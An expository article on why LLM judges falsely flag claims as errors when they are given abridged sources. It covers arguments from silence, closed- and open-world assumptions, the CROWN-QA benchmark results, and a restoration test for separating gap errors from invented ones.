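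People can also treat a gap in the source as an error in the summary. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) lists a human-written summary about 30 threatened jobs at two First Milk creameries as factually inconsistent. The source reports ten job losses at one site and twenty at another, which fits the total, but it never names the company. The source begins with "Bosses said the move was part of an efficiency drive", so an earlier sentence seems to be missing here too.

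In an example from *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), a summary describes the footballer Michael O'Halloran's hopes of playing under Tommy Wright, the manager of St Johnstone. The annotator objected that the source gave neither man's first name and did not mention the club, and asked for these details to be removed. Removing them is sensible if a summary may contain only what its source supports, but their absence from the source doesn't show that any of them were false.

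Another annotator in the same work objected to a summary that placed a murder in Middlesbrough, explaining that the woman "was found in Stephen Street and not" there. A street can be in a town, so this reason doesn't show an error. The summary may still have named the wrong town, in which case the annotator was right to object but gave a bad reason, like the judge that rejects claim C because the clinic had closed.

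### Code without the rest of the program

Functions in a software project often rely on other code in the project, so a judge that sees only one function has an incomplete source. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a description of what a function should do, its name and inputs, and the code of a proposed version, and asked whether the code was correct. They compared the models' verdicts with test results for 1,405 Java functions and 1,281 Python functions.

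The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, rejected 28% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 54% of the Python functions that did. The researchers read 15 wrong rejections and 15 wrong acceptances from each model to find out why the judges made mistakes. Some judges had rejected correct code because it used elements they could not see. This is close to a gap error, since the judges treated those elements as though they did not exist.

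But it was not the main cause of wrong rejections. In 33% of them, the judge criticised lines that weren't in the code or complained that the code lacked something it had. In another 19%, it misunderstood the code.

Missing context accounted for a larger share of the wrong acceptances, at 32%. In these cases, a judge approved faulty code because the code it was given did not show that the function needed something from elsewhere in the project. Similarly, a judge checking text may accept the false claim about 60 patients if it is not given the sentence about 40.

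Crupi and colleagues also repeated their analysis on the 80 Java and 58 Python problems that needed no code beyond the language's standard library. The judges did about as well as before, and the researchers concluded that lack of context was not a major factor. This is good evidence that supplying the whole project would not have fixed most of the errors. Unseen code could still explain some of them, because these functions could use the standard Java library, and some of the judges' complaints concerned that library.

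Missing context may have contributed to another result. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, although all of them passed their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human-written code looks less natural to a language model than code written by another model. Human programmers may also have relied more on other parts of their projects, which the judge couldn't see, but the study doesn't test this explanation separately.

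### Why relevance survives shortening

Shortening a document can do very little harm when the judge's task is different, such as grading how relevant documents are to a query in order to evaluate a search engine. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B grade relevance from full documents and from summaries of at most about 80 or 120 tokens. They compared these grades, which ran from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), with those of human assessors who had read the full documents.

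Two of the three collections were a weak test because their texts were already short, and using summaries reduced the total input by less than 10%. Documents in the third, RAG-24, averaged about 363 tokens, so an 80-token summary kept less than a quarter of the length. The table gives the results for RAG-24, with agreement measured by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

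| What the judge read | GPT-4o: agreement with people | GPT-4o: graded irrelevant | Llama-3.1-8B: agreement with people | Llama-3.1-8B: graded irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 0.493 | 21.1% | 0.198 | 21.0% |
| 120-token summary | 0.497 | 26.2% | 0.247 | 35.9% |
| 80-token summary | 0.493 | 26.1% | 0.165 | 13.3% |

GPT-4o agreed with the human assessors as well when it graded summaries as when it graded full documents, but it rated about 5 percentage points more of the documents irrelevant, perhaps because the summaries had dropped passing mentions of the subject. This brought it closer to the human assessors, who rated 37.3% irrelevant, a larger share than GPT-4o had when it graded the full documents. The lost information may have offset part of an existing bias. The smaller model was much less stable, and its share of irrelevant grades rose with one summary length and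 fell with the other.

Mohtadi and colleagues also used the grades to rank competing search systems. GPT-4o's grades produced nearly the same rankings whether it read summaries or full documents. But the researchers could do this only for the two collections of short texts, so the result is weak evidence about heavy shortening. Each ranking also combines grades for many documents, so individual mistakes can balance out, which can't happen with a false error in a single hospital letter.

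Relevance probably survives shortening mainly because documents repeat their topic. A document about a clinic is likely to mention the clinic in many sentences, and almost any of them shows what the document is about, but the date the clinic reopened may appear only once.

Shortening a source can remove a detail while leaving the topic clear. Suppose each sentence has a chance p of surviving the cut, independently of the others. If k sentences reveal the topic, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is about 89%, while a detail that appears in only one sentence has a 20% chance of surviving.

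A shortened source can lead to a false contradiction when it keeps a misleading sentence, such as "The clinic closed on 3 March", but omits the one that corrects it, such as a sentence saying the clinic reopened. If there is one sentence of each kind, and each is kept at random and independently with probability p, the chance of this is p(1 − p). That is 16% when a fifth of the text remains, 25% when half remains and 9% when nine tenths remains. A moderate cut can therefore be riskier than a severe one, which would usually remove the misleading sentence too. Real summarisers don't choose sentences at random, and a good one that kept the closure would tend to keep the reopening, but the dragon's summary shows that this doesn't always happen.

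Relevance grades are less reliable on a shortened source when the query is about a detail. The abridged clinic source is still useful to someone searching for closures in March, but it omits the number of patients Dr Osei saw. A judge would have good reason to grade it irrelevant to a query about that number, even though the full source has the answer.

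## When a source's silence counts against a claim

A judge given only "The clinic closed on 3 March" can reject the correct claim about Dr Osei's 40 patients in two ways. It can assume that the clinic was still closed on 12 March, or it can reason that a record of the clinic would have included the 40 patients if there had been any, and this one doesn't. The second is an *argument from silence*, which treats a statement's absence from a source as evidence that the statement is false.

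Arguments of this kind can be good. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (2012) discusses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a stable dog did nothing on the night someone took a racehorse. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works because the dog would have barked at a stranger.

### The argument and its two weak premises

Suppose the clinic also keeps a log of the patients Dr Osei saw there on 12 March. A generated letter claims that Mr Hall was one of them, but his name isn't in the log. The argument against the letter has three premises and a conclusion:

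1. The log is complete on a certain matter, M, which is who Dr Osei's patients at the clinic were that day.
2. The claim about Mr Hall falls within M.
3. The log does not contain the claim.
4. So the claim is false.

The argument is valid, because a complete log would list Mr Hall if Dr Osei had seen him there. A judge can check that his name is missing by reading the log and allowing for misspellings. It is harder to establish what the log covers and whether it is complete.

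Few sources are complete, and they rarely indicate where the gaps are. An amendment record, for example, doesn't flag the replacements it left out. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) lists several reasons why large databases of facts, such as Wikidata, have gaps. The documents behind them are incomplete or hard to get at, the people who maintain them run out of time, and software that extracts facts from text misses some (on one popular test, the best programs found only 75%).

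Some lists can't be complete until someone defines more tightly what belongs on them. Albert Einstein's hobbies included playing the violin, but Razniewski and colleagues ask whether going for a walk or eating chocolate should count too.

The scope premise may be false even when a claim seems to fall within M. The log covers patients whom Dr Osei saw at the clinic. If the letter says only that Dr Osei saw Mr Hall on 12 March, this could have been a home visit, which a complete log would omit. The boundaries of M can also be vague. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether a scientist's awards include a prize from her high school, or one that she turned down. A list of awards could be complete by one standard and still omit a prize that the generated text correctly mentions.

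A statement that a list is complete can become false when the source is shortened. The subset argument works only if the remaining sentences keep their meaning, but "These are all the patients Dr Osei saw" changes meaning whenever a name is deleted, because "these" refers to the names that are left. If the log is cut from 40 names to 10 and keeps that sentence, it contradicts true claims that Dr Osei saw the other 30 patients.

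### Closed and open worlds

Database researchers faced this problem long before LLM judges existed. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) describes two policies for handling missing facts. Under the *closed-world assumption*, a statement is false if the database neither contains nor implies it. For example, if an airline's database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight is assumed not to connect them. Under the *open-world assumption*, a statement is unknown if the database implies neither the statement nor its negation.

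The two policies can give very different answers. In one of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers and three students, and has four entries recording who teaches whom. If someone asks which teachers do not teach student B, the closed-world answer is the two teachers with no entry for B. The open-world answer is an empty list, because the database contains no negative facts. To get the expected answer under the open-world policy, someone would have to enter all eight negative facts too. In larger databases, negative facts usually outnumber positive ones by far more, so it is practical to store only the positive ones and treat everything else as false.

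Reiter pointed out that the closed-world assumption requires a database with no gaps. If nobody knows whether a teacher has a certain student, leaving out the entry amounts to recording that the answer is no. The closed-world assumption is therefore a default, like the assumption that a closed clinic stays closed. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* surveys both kinds of default.

The closed-world assumption can even make a consistent source inconsistent. Suppose a record states only that Dr Osei or Dr Lind was on duty. The record doesn't imply that Dr Osei was on duty, so under the closed-world assumption Dr Osei was not. The same reasoning rules out Dr Lind, so neither was on duty, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent database made up only of *Horn clauses*, a restricted type of statement that can't express a choice between two positive facts.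 Medical notes often express such choices, for example when a doctor suspects either pneumonia or heart failure.

Neither policy works for a whole document. Razniewski and colleagues use a small record about Marie Curie that lists only her Polish citizenship. A closed-world reader correctly concludes that she was not Australian, but also wrongly concludes that she was not French. An open-world reader avoids this mistake but can never answer "no" from a record that contains only positive facts.

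The usual compromise is to treat a source as complete only within a stated scope. A *completeness assertion* specifies which part of a record has no gaps, such as the list of people whose research Curie supervised. If that list is complete and Louis de Broglie isn't on it, she did not supervise him. The record could still be missing one of her citizenships, because the assertion doesn't cover them.

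Without such an assertion, the text may still contain clues to whether it is complete, and a total is one of the best. In the same example, Curie won 37 awards and the record lists two, or about 5%, so its silence about any other award means very little. If Dr Osei is known to have seen 40 patients, a log with ten names is incomplete. Some questions also have only one answer, such as where a person was born, and a record that gives that answer is complete on that point.

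Wording can suggest completeness too. A reader of "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" will probably assume that she had no other children, although the sentence doesn't say so. Researchers have trained programs to recognise when a passage lists everything of a given kind. The programs scored between 45% and 75% on F1, a measure that penalises both false detections and missed ones, so this clue is hard to use reliably.

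### When silence justifies a "no"

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state a formal condition for answering "no" from silence. Let S(q) be the scope of a question q, and S(E) the scope that the evidence E claims to cover. If E does not support the fact in question, "no" is justified only if both of these hold:

- E is complete for S(E).
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), meaning that everything in the question's scope is also in the evidence's scope.

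Otherwise the right answer is "unknown". The reasoning is the same as for the log. If the evidence is complete and its scope covers the question's, it would include the fact if the fact were true. If part of the question's scope lies outside the evidence's, the fact could be true without appearing in the evidence.

Min and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The reader sees a list of titles, none of which contains that phrase. If the list is the official index for the whole conference, the answer is no. If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is unknown. The answer is also unknown if the list is the complete official index for the main track, because the paper could have appeared in another track. That index would justify a "no" if the question were only about the main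 track.

Drug labels in the United States have a short section called Highlights, which carries a notice that it doesn't include all the information needed to use the drug. Suppose a generated text claims that a label lists kidney disease as a *contraindication*, a condition that rules out using the drug. A judge can report an error if the label's full list of contraindications omits kidney disease, but not if it has only the Highlights. Even the full list doesn't show that the drug is safe for people with kidney disease, because the list is complete only for contraindications.

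A biography that doesn't mention a prison term is a harder case, because biographies seldom state what they cover completely. How strongly the omission counts against a claim that the subject went to prison depends on m, the probability that the biography would mention a prison term if there had been one. Suppose the claim initially has a 50% chance of being true and the biographer would not invent a prison term. If the judge finds no mention of one, Bayes' rule gives the claim a probability of (1 − m)/(2 − m), which is about 9% when m is 0.9.

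If the judge has only a summary that keeps each fact from the book with a probability of 0.2, the chance that the summary would mention a real prison term is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the probability that the claim is true is about 45%. The summary's silence is therefore almost no evidence against the claim, although the full book's silence was strong evidence. A good summary would be more likely to keep a prison term than an ordinary detail, so its silence would count for somewhat more. A biographer who is a friend of the subject may deliberately leave out a prison term, which lowers m for the book as well.

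*The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* offers a different account, in which an argument from silence depends on the perceived authority of the person making it and the audience's willingness to accept that authority. That account may explain why people find such arguments convincing, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a judge's report is correct.

### Fiction, where there may be nothing to find

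Whether a real person went to prison has an answer even if their biography doesn't mention it, but some questions about a fictional character have no answer. In *Truth in fiction*, Lewis (1978) proposed considering the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. On his account, a statement is true in the story if it is true in those of these worlds that differ least from the real one, or from the world as the story's original community believed it to be.

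On this account, a story contains truths that its text never mentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the example that Sherlock Holmes had a liver. But it is not true in the stories that his liver was of average size, because nothing in them determines its size. A closed-world reader would have to deny that it was average, larger than average or smaller than average, although any liver must be one of the three. An open-world reader would call the size unknown, which wrongly suggests that there is a size to discover.

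If a generated text claims that Holmes had an average-sized liver, it adds something to the stories but doesn't contradict them, and no missing page could change that verdict. But a judge with only a summary can't tell whether the original leaves a question open or answers it in a sentence that someone cut. For example, the summary of the fairy tale about the sleeping dragon left out how he woke up, although the tale itself explains it.

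Readers also fill a story's gaps with what they know from other stories, not just facts about the real world. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) gives the example of a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire partly because dragons in other stories do. A judge that fills the same gap with facts from biology may report fire-breathing as an error, much as Ahuja and colleagues' detector sometimes flagged magic as a plot hole.

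### Testing models on coverage: CROWN-QA

Min and colleagues built CROWN-QA to test whether language models can tell when a source's silence justifies a "no". In every question, the evidence doesn't support the fact being asked about, and the model has to choose between "no" and "unknown".

The main part has 2,500 pairs of made-up examples about student records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. The two examples in a pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in how they describe the source's coverage. One pair asks whether a conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, and lists three other titles. The answer is no when the list comes from the "master index" of the proceedings, and unknown when it comes from the "highlights digest". A model that always gave the same answer would get half the examples right,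 but would never get both examples in a pair right. Random guessing would get both right in 25% of the pairs.

In half of the pairs, the second version has incomplete evidence. In the other half, its evidence is complete but covers the wrong scope, such as the main track alone. The examples also vary in how they convey coverage. Some state it outright, some paraphrase it, and some only imply it through the type of source, as with the "highlights digest". A fourth group mentions a complete source without establishing that the facts shown cover the question.

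The experiment covered three fairly small models: Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B. The plain prompt asked whether the absence of the fact justified a negative answer, but gave no rule for deciding. With this prompt, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where the evidence did not cover the question. They made the opposite mistake, answering "unknown" when the evidence was complete, in 22%, 12% and 1% of cases. Gemma got both answers right in 23% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing.

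The models had more trouble with incomplete evidence than with evidence that had the wrong scope. With the plain prompt, they answered "no" to both versions in 57%, 68% and 98% of pairs with incomplete evidence, but in 15%, 13% and 54% of pairs with the wrong scope.

The models did worst when the text only implied that the evidence was incomplete. Under the four main prompts, they recognised this in 0% to 28% of cases, although they recognised implied completeness in 82% to 100%. Across all seven prompts, the best result for implied incompleteness was 58%, which Qwen achieved when prompted to review its first answer. But the same prompt reduced its score on implied completeness to 54%, so Qwen was answering "unknown" about half the time whether the source was complete or not.

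The correct answers in this part of the test come from how the researchers generated the examples, and there is no human score for comparison. People might reasonably disagree about whether a "briefing summary" or an "activity feed" lists everything, so some of these mistakes may be debatable. But that can't explain Gemma's results, because under three of the four main prompts it answered "no" every time in this group, whether the titles came from a master index or a highlights digest.

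### What different prompts changed

The table shows how the errors changed with the prompt. The first number in each cell is the percentage of wrong "no" answers when the evidence did not cover the question. The second is the percentage of wrong "unknown" answers when the evidence did cover it.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
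| States the rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule, with "unknown" if unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
| Rule, with a review of the first answer | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Describes both scopes first | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Describes both scopes, with reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

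Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" if unsure halved its wrong "no" answers compared with the rule alone, but more than doubled its wrong "unknown" answers. Reviewing the first answer made Qwen more likely to answer "unknown" and Gemma more likely to answer "no". A prompt that forbids a judge from treating silence as evidence against a claim goes further than any of these, and would make the judge miss the false claim about Mr Hall even with the complete log.

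Compared with the plain prompt, stating the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced both wrong "no" answers and wrong "unknown" answers for Qwen and Haiku. For Gemma, it cut wrong "no" answers by two thirds but raised wrong "unknown" answers by four percentage points. Given these results, Min and colleagues seem slightly too pessimistic in concluding that prompting redistributes errors more than it removes them.

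But the improvement depended on how clearly the text stated its coverage. Among pairs with incomplete evidence, the models using this prompt got at least 95% right when the text stated its coverage outright, but 9%, 15% and 6% when the text only implied it. Better instructions helped the models apply the rule, but didn't help them notice that a "highlights digest" leaves things out.

In response to the prompts that asked for both scopes, the model first described what the question covered, then what the evidence covered and whether it was complete, and finally decided whether the evidence was enough. The first mistake was in the description of the evidence in 50% of Qwen's wrong answers, 45% of Haiku's and 72% of Gemma's. In about a quarter of each model's wrong answers, it was in the description of the question's scope. These figures come from an automatic check of what the models wrote,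 which may not match how they reached their answers.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of examples from real documents, about half from the proceedings of language-processing conferences and half from US drug labels. Each set has one question and three versions of the evidence. One question, for example, is whether the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function" appears in the Warnings and Precautions section of a label for atropine. The answer is no if the model is given the whole section and the phrase isn't there. It is unknown if the model is given only the subsection on blood pressure, or only the Highlights, which include a notice that they are incomplete.

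The questions about conference proceedings covered two collections of papers. The models were again better at noticing that a source had the wrong scope than that a list was incomplete. Using the rule and step-by-step reasoning, they correctly answered "unknown" in 94% to 100% of cases when they had the full index of only one collection. When they had some of the titles from both, Qwen was right 67% of the time, Haiku 28% and Gemma 3%.

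The explicit notice in the Highlights helped some models more than others. With the plain prompt, Haiku still answered "no" from the Highlights 81% of the time. The rule and step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 15%. Gemma was right 99% of the time even with the plain prompt.

Qwen's errors on the real documents were mostly in the opposite direction from its errors on the made-up examples. With the plain prompt, it gave the correct "no" for only 35% of the complete proceedings and 25% of the complete label sections. When the prompt stated the rule without asking for reasoning, Qwen answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those with complete evidence. Correcting for the bias measured on the made-up examples could therefore make Qwen perform worse on real documents.

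CROWN-QA tests question answering by small models, so applying its results to frontier LLM judges is an extrapolation. Checking a letter is a different task, and a stronger model may be much better at noticing that a digest is incomplete. But it still needs some sign that text is missing. If someone cuts Dr Osei's log to ten names under the heading "Patients seen on 12 March" and gives the judge nothing else, the text looks the same as a complete log from a quiet day.

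## Telling an error the judge invented from one the cut produced

Some of a judge's false reports are reasonable conclusions that the missing text would have overturned, and others are misreadings of the text it had. The two kinds look alike, but supplying the missing text does little to correct a misreading.

### Three outcomes

Anyone who checks a reported error against the full source will reach one of three results:

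- A *real error* is one where the full source contradicts the claim.
- A *gap error* is a false report that arises because the abridged source lacks the text that would have prevented it.
- An *invented error* is a false report that the text in front of the judge does not justify, even on a charitable reading.

The reason a judge gives shows whether an error is a gap error or an invented one. Suppose two judges read the abridged clinic source and both reject claim B, about Dr Osei's 40 patients. One cites the closure, which is a gap error. The other says Dr Osei was on leave that day, which is an invented error because nothing in the text suggests it.

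Missing evidence can account for most of a judge's mistakes when the source is very long. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tests judges on video that can last a day or more, so a search program chooses which parts they see. The paper examines 100 wrong verdicts by the four strongest judges. In about 61%, the search program never found the deciding evidence, and in another 15% it found the right half-minute but gave the judge the wrong frames. Bad reasoning explained about 16% and misread images about 6%. These were wrong verdicts on pairs, not false error reports, so the shares may differ for a judge that checks claims.

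*CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), which covers questions about Canadian case law, checked by hand about 25 claims that a judge had marked as unsupported, and found many reports of a different kind. For 38% of the claims, the judge had objected to sentences that only introduced the answer or drew the documents together, such as a restatement of the user's question. In another case, the program that prepared the claims had replaced "the employer" with "the government", so the judge checked a claim that wasn't in the answer.

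### False reports with the whole source in view

To measure how often judges invent errors, researchers have to give them the complete source text. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for this called FINAL. It has 1,405 texts with summaries, in which people marked 2,131 errors. An error is anything in a summary that cannot be verified from the text, and the model has to describe each one in words.

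The best of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.67. About a third of the errors it reported were false, although it had the whole text. The others were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. All four date from 2024, and current judges probably do better.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 100 false reports from each model into five kinds. They illustrate the kinds with a short text about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid and a summary that agrees with the text.

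| Kind of false report | What the model reported | Why the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The text never mentions the samples returning to Earth. | The text does mention it. |
| Missed deduction | The text doesn't identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese. | The text describes a Japanese spacecraft landing and then the Hayabusa2 probe touching down, which are the same craft. |
| Omission | The summary leaves out that the mission was a major achievement. | A summary can leave things out and still be accurate. |
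| Overly literal reading | The summary has "spacecraft" where the text has "probe". | Either word fits. |
| Invention | The summary implies that the landing was recent. | "Has returned" doesn't imply that. |

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common of the five kinds. An omission report faults the summary for leaving out a detail, whereas a gap error comes from a detail missing from the source. Omission reports also broke the prompt's instruction to look only at facts in the summary. All five kinds are invented errors as defined above, since the models had the text that showed the reports were wrong.

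The same complaint can be an invented error or a gap error, depending on which text the judge was given. If someone cuts the sentence about a Japanese spacecraft, the remaining text doesn't identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese. A judge that then reports "Japan's" as unsupported has read that text correctly.

It is also easy to mistake a true report for a false one. FINAL builds on an earlier collection annotated by people. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest further errors and reviewed the suggestions themselves. This raised the number of marked errors by 31% and revealed at least one error in 128 of the 500 summaries previously labelled consistent. Without that review, models would have been penalised for correctly reporting these errors.

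It is sometimes unclear whether a reported error is real. One text said "the time came" for the astronaut Chris Hadfield's departure from the space station, and the summary said he left. The researchers could not decide whether this was an error and dropped 181 such examples.

Sorting false reports into finer categories is even less reliable. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examines 148 false reports by a judge that checked database queries. The researchers sorted the reports with keyword rules, then had GPT-4o-mini sort them again. Agreement between the two sortings (kappa) was only 0.29 with seven categories and 0.47 when these were reduced to two. This is a reason to use only a few broad categories.

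### When the judge already knows the answer

A judge's own knowledge can make it miss an error as well as invent one. The errors that the models in FINAL missed most often were true details that the text didn't contain, such as the asteroid's name, Ryugu. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 150 errors that GPT-4o missed, and 102 were of this kind.

To test whether knowledge was the cause, they replaced the true details with similar false ones, for example swapping London for another British city. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of them. Every example in the sample was one it had already missed, so it might have caught some of the original errors on a second try, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large change.

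*Judging Against the Reference* describes the opposite experiment, in which the judge's knowledge made it reject answers it should have accepted. The judge had to grade a candidate answer to a question against a reference answer, which the researchers had swapped for a wrong one. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, they replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell. A candidate answer of "Bing Russell" then matched the reference, so the judge should have marked it correct.

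They tried this with thirteen judges. The table shows how often five of them accepted a candidate answer that matched a randomly swapped reference, on about 1,000 general-knowledge questions (NQ-Open) and 1,000 science questions (SciQ).

| Judge | NQ-Open | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 98.2% | 94.4% |
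| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o accepted about 95% of matching answers when the reference was the original one, so it could do the task. It did better when the wrong reference was plausible, accepting 71.2% and 60.5%. When the replacement reference was an answer GPT-4o already treated as correct, it lost almost no accuracy.

The paper presents this as a general weakness of LLM judges, but its figures suggest that newer reasoning models have largely overcome it. GPT-5's remaining mistakes were mostly of the opposite kind, in which it accepted the true answer against the swapped reference, as it did 7% to 8% of the time.

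Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss of accuracy on NQ-Open from 37.3 to 22.5 percentage points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli example, it reasoned that the reference was wrong and the right answer was Shere Khan.

This matters for shortened sources because a judge can fill a gap with information from its training data. If a cut removes the name of the asteroid, a judge whose training data included the name may still accept the claim, so no gap error occurs. A judge can't fill in how many patients Dr Osei saw, because that number is in a private record. Tests that use famous events may therefore underestimate how many gap errors a judge will make on private records.

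### The restoration test

If someone still has the full source, the surest way to classify a reported error is to judge the claim again with the missing text restored. The test has four steps:

1. Give the judge the claim and the abridged source. Ask for a verdict, the passage it relies on and any assumption it makes.
2. Check that the passage is in the abridged source and that it could conflict with the claim, granting any reasonable assumption.
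3. Give the same judge the claim and the full source in a new session, with the same instructions and without its earlier verdict.
4. If the full source contradicts the claim, the error is real. If it doesn't, the report was a gap error when restoring the text removes a conflict that passed step 2, and an invented error when no such conflict existed.

Asking the judge to cite the passage behind each complaint can itself reduce false reports. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required these citations, false reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

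The table shows how the test applies to the four claims about the clinic if the judge was asked to report contradictions and flagged all four.

| Claim | Reason given from the abridged source | Could the passage conflict? | Full source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The clinic closed on 5 March. | It closed on 3 March. | Yes | Contradicts the claim | Real error |
| B. Dr Osei saw 40 patients there on 12 March. | The clinic had closed. | Yes, if it was still closed | Supports the claim | Gap error |
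| C. Dr Osei saw 60 patients there on 12 March. | The clinic had closed. | Yes, if it was still closed | Contradicts the claim, because the number was 40 | Real error, wrong reason |
| D. The clinic has a garden. | The source mentions no garden. | No | Doesn't address the claim | Invented error |

Claim C shows why the record must include the reasons. The judge flags the claim both times, so a program that compares only the verdicts would report that the cut did no harm.

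Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, counted a judge's error report as correct only if its explanation was also right. They had two models rewrite 51 pieces of Android code that used outdated functions, then asked GPT-5-mini to find any names the models had made up. Under this rule, GPT-5-mini's precision was 0.67 on one model's code and 0.50 on the other's.

GPT-5-mini had the old and new functions' signatures but not the full Android specification. A simple program that looked up each name in the specification made no false reports and found 73% and 90% of the made-up names. The specification is a complete list of public names, so a name's absence from it is evidence that the name was made up. But the comparison changed both the method and the source, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5-mini would have gained from the specification.

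A judge's error can be a gap error even if the full source doesn't confirm the claim. For example, a judge with the abridged source may reject the claim that Dr Osei saw patients at the clinic on 11 March because the clinic had closed. The full source doesn't mention what Dr Osei did on the 11th, but it gives the clinic's reopening date as the 10th, which removes the judge's reason for rejecting the claim.

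The case is harder when the record never mentioned the reopening. Restoring every available sentence then leaves the judge's reason as strong as before, so the test can't show whether the clinic was open. A person can only note the assumption and look for evidence elsewhere, such as in the appointment book.

A flag can also disappear wrongly, because a judge with a longer source to read can overlook a contradiction it noticed in the short version. Kumar and colleagues found that placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge should therefore cite the passage that led it to drop the flag, which for claim B would be the sentence about the reopening or the one about the 40 patients.

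Adding back only that sentence is a more precise check. If the flag disappears once "It reopened on 10 March" is restored after "The clinic closed on 3 March", the missing sentence very likely caused the flag. Adding a similar amount of unrelated text instead is a good control, because extra text can affect a judge whatever it contains. In one of Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a plausible but wrong document raised false reports from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

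### Five judges, before and after

In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a restoration test after finding a fault in their own software. They were using LLM judges to check the work of agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A step can consist only of a tool call, such as a request to change a booking. The program that prepared the records for the judges had copied the agents' messages but left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps to be judged looked blank.

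The researchers put the calls back and compared the verdicts. Half of the steps were correct and half were wrong, according to existing labels. Each judge assessed every step twice, and a flag counted only if it appeared both times. The table covers records that stopped at the step being judged.

| Judge | Flags on 30 correct steps: calls missing → restored | Flags on 30 wrong steps: calls missing → restored |
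|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 → 7 | 22 → 20 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 17 → 7 | 21 → 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15 → 9 | 22 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 → 9 | 8 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 → 2 | 2 → 20 |

The missing text affected the judges differently. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged most of the blank steps, and its false reports fell by more than two thirds once the calls were restored. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to decide on a blank step, which the instructions allowed. As a result, it made no false reports but missed nearly all of the wrong steps.

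GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 22 wrong steps without the calls and 20 with them, so a test on wrong steps alone would have shown almost no effect from removing the calls. But the judge couldn't have detected a mistake in an action that was missing from its text. It was right by luck when it flagged those steps, like the judge that rejects claim C because the clinic had closed.

Four of the five judges still flagged seven to nine correct steps after the repair. Some of these reports may be invented errors. Others may be gap errors of a different sort, because the repaired records were still incomplete and about half lacked the tool definitions. The study covers only 30 agent runs from one system, but its judges are much more recent than those in FINAL.

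### Separating an effect from noise

A single changed verdict is weak evidence that the cut caused the change, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same text. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a judge assessed the same 200 pieces of reasoning twice. Its two answers on whether the reasoning contained a false premise agreed 92% of the time. At that rate, 80 verdicts in a batch of 1,000 would change even if the source stayed the same.

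To allow for this, a team can collect a batch of claims that people have confirmed to be correct and have the judge assess each one twice, once with the abridged source and once with the full source. Only the claims that the judge flags with one source but not the other provide evidence about the effect of the cut.

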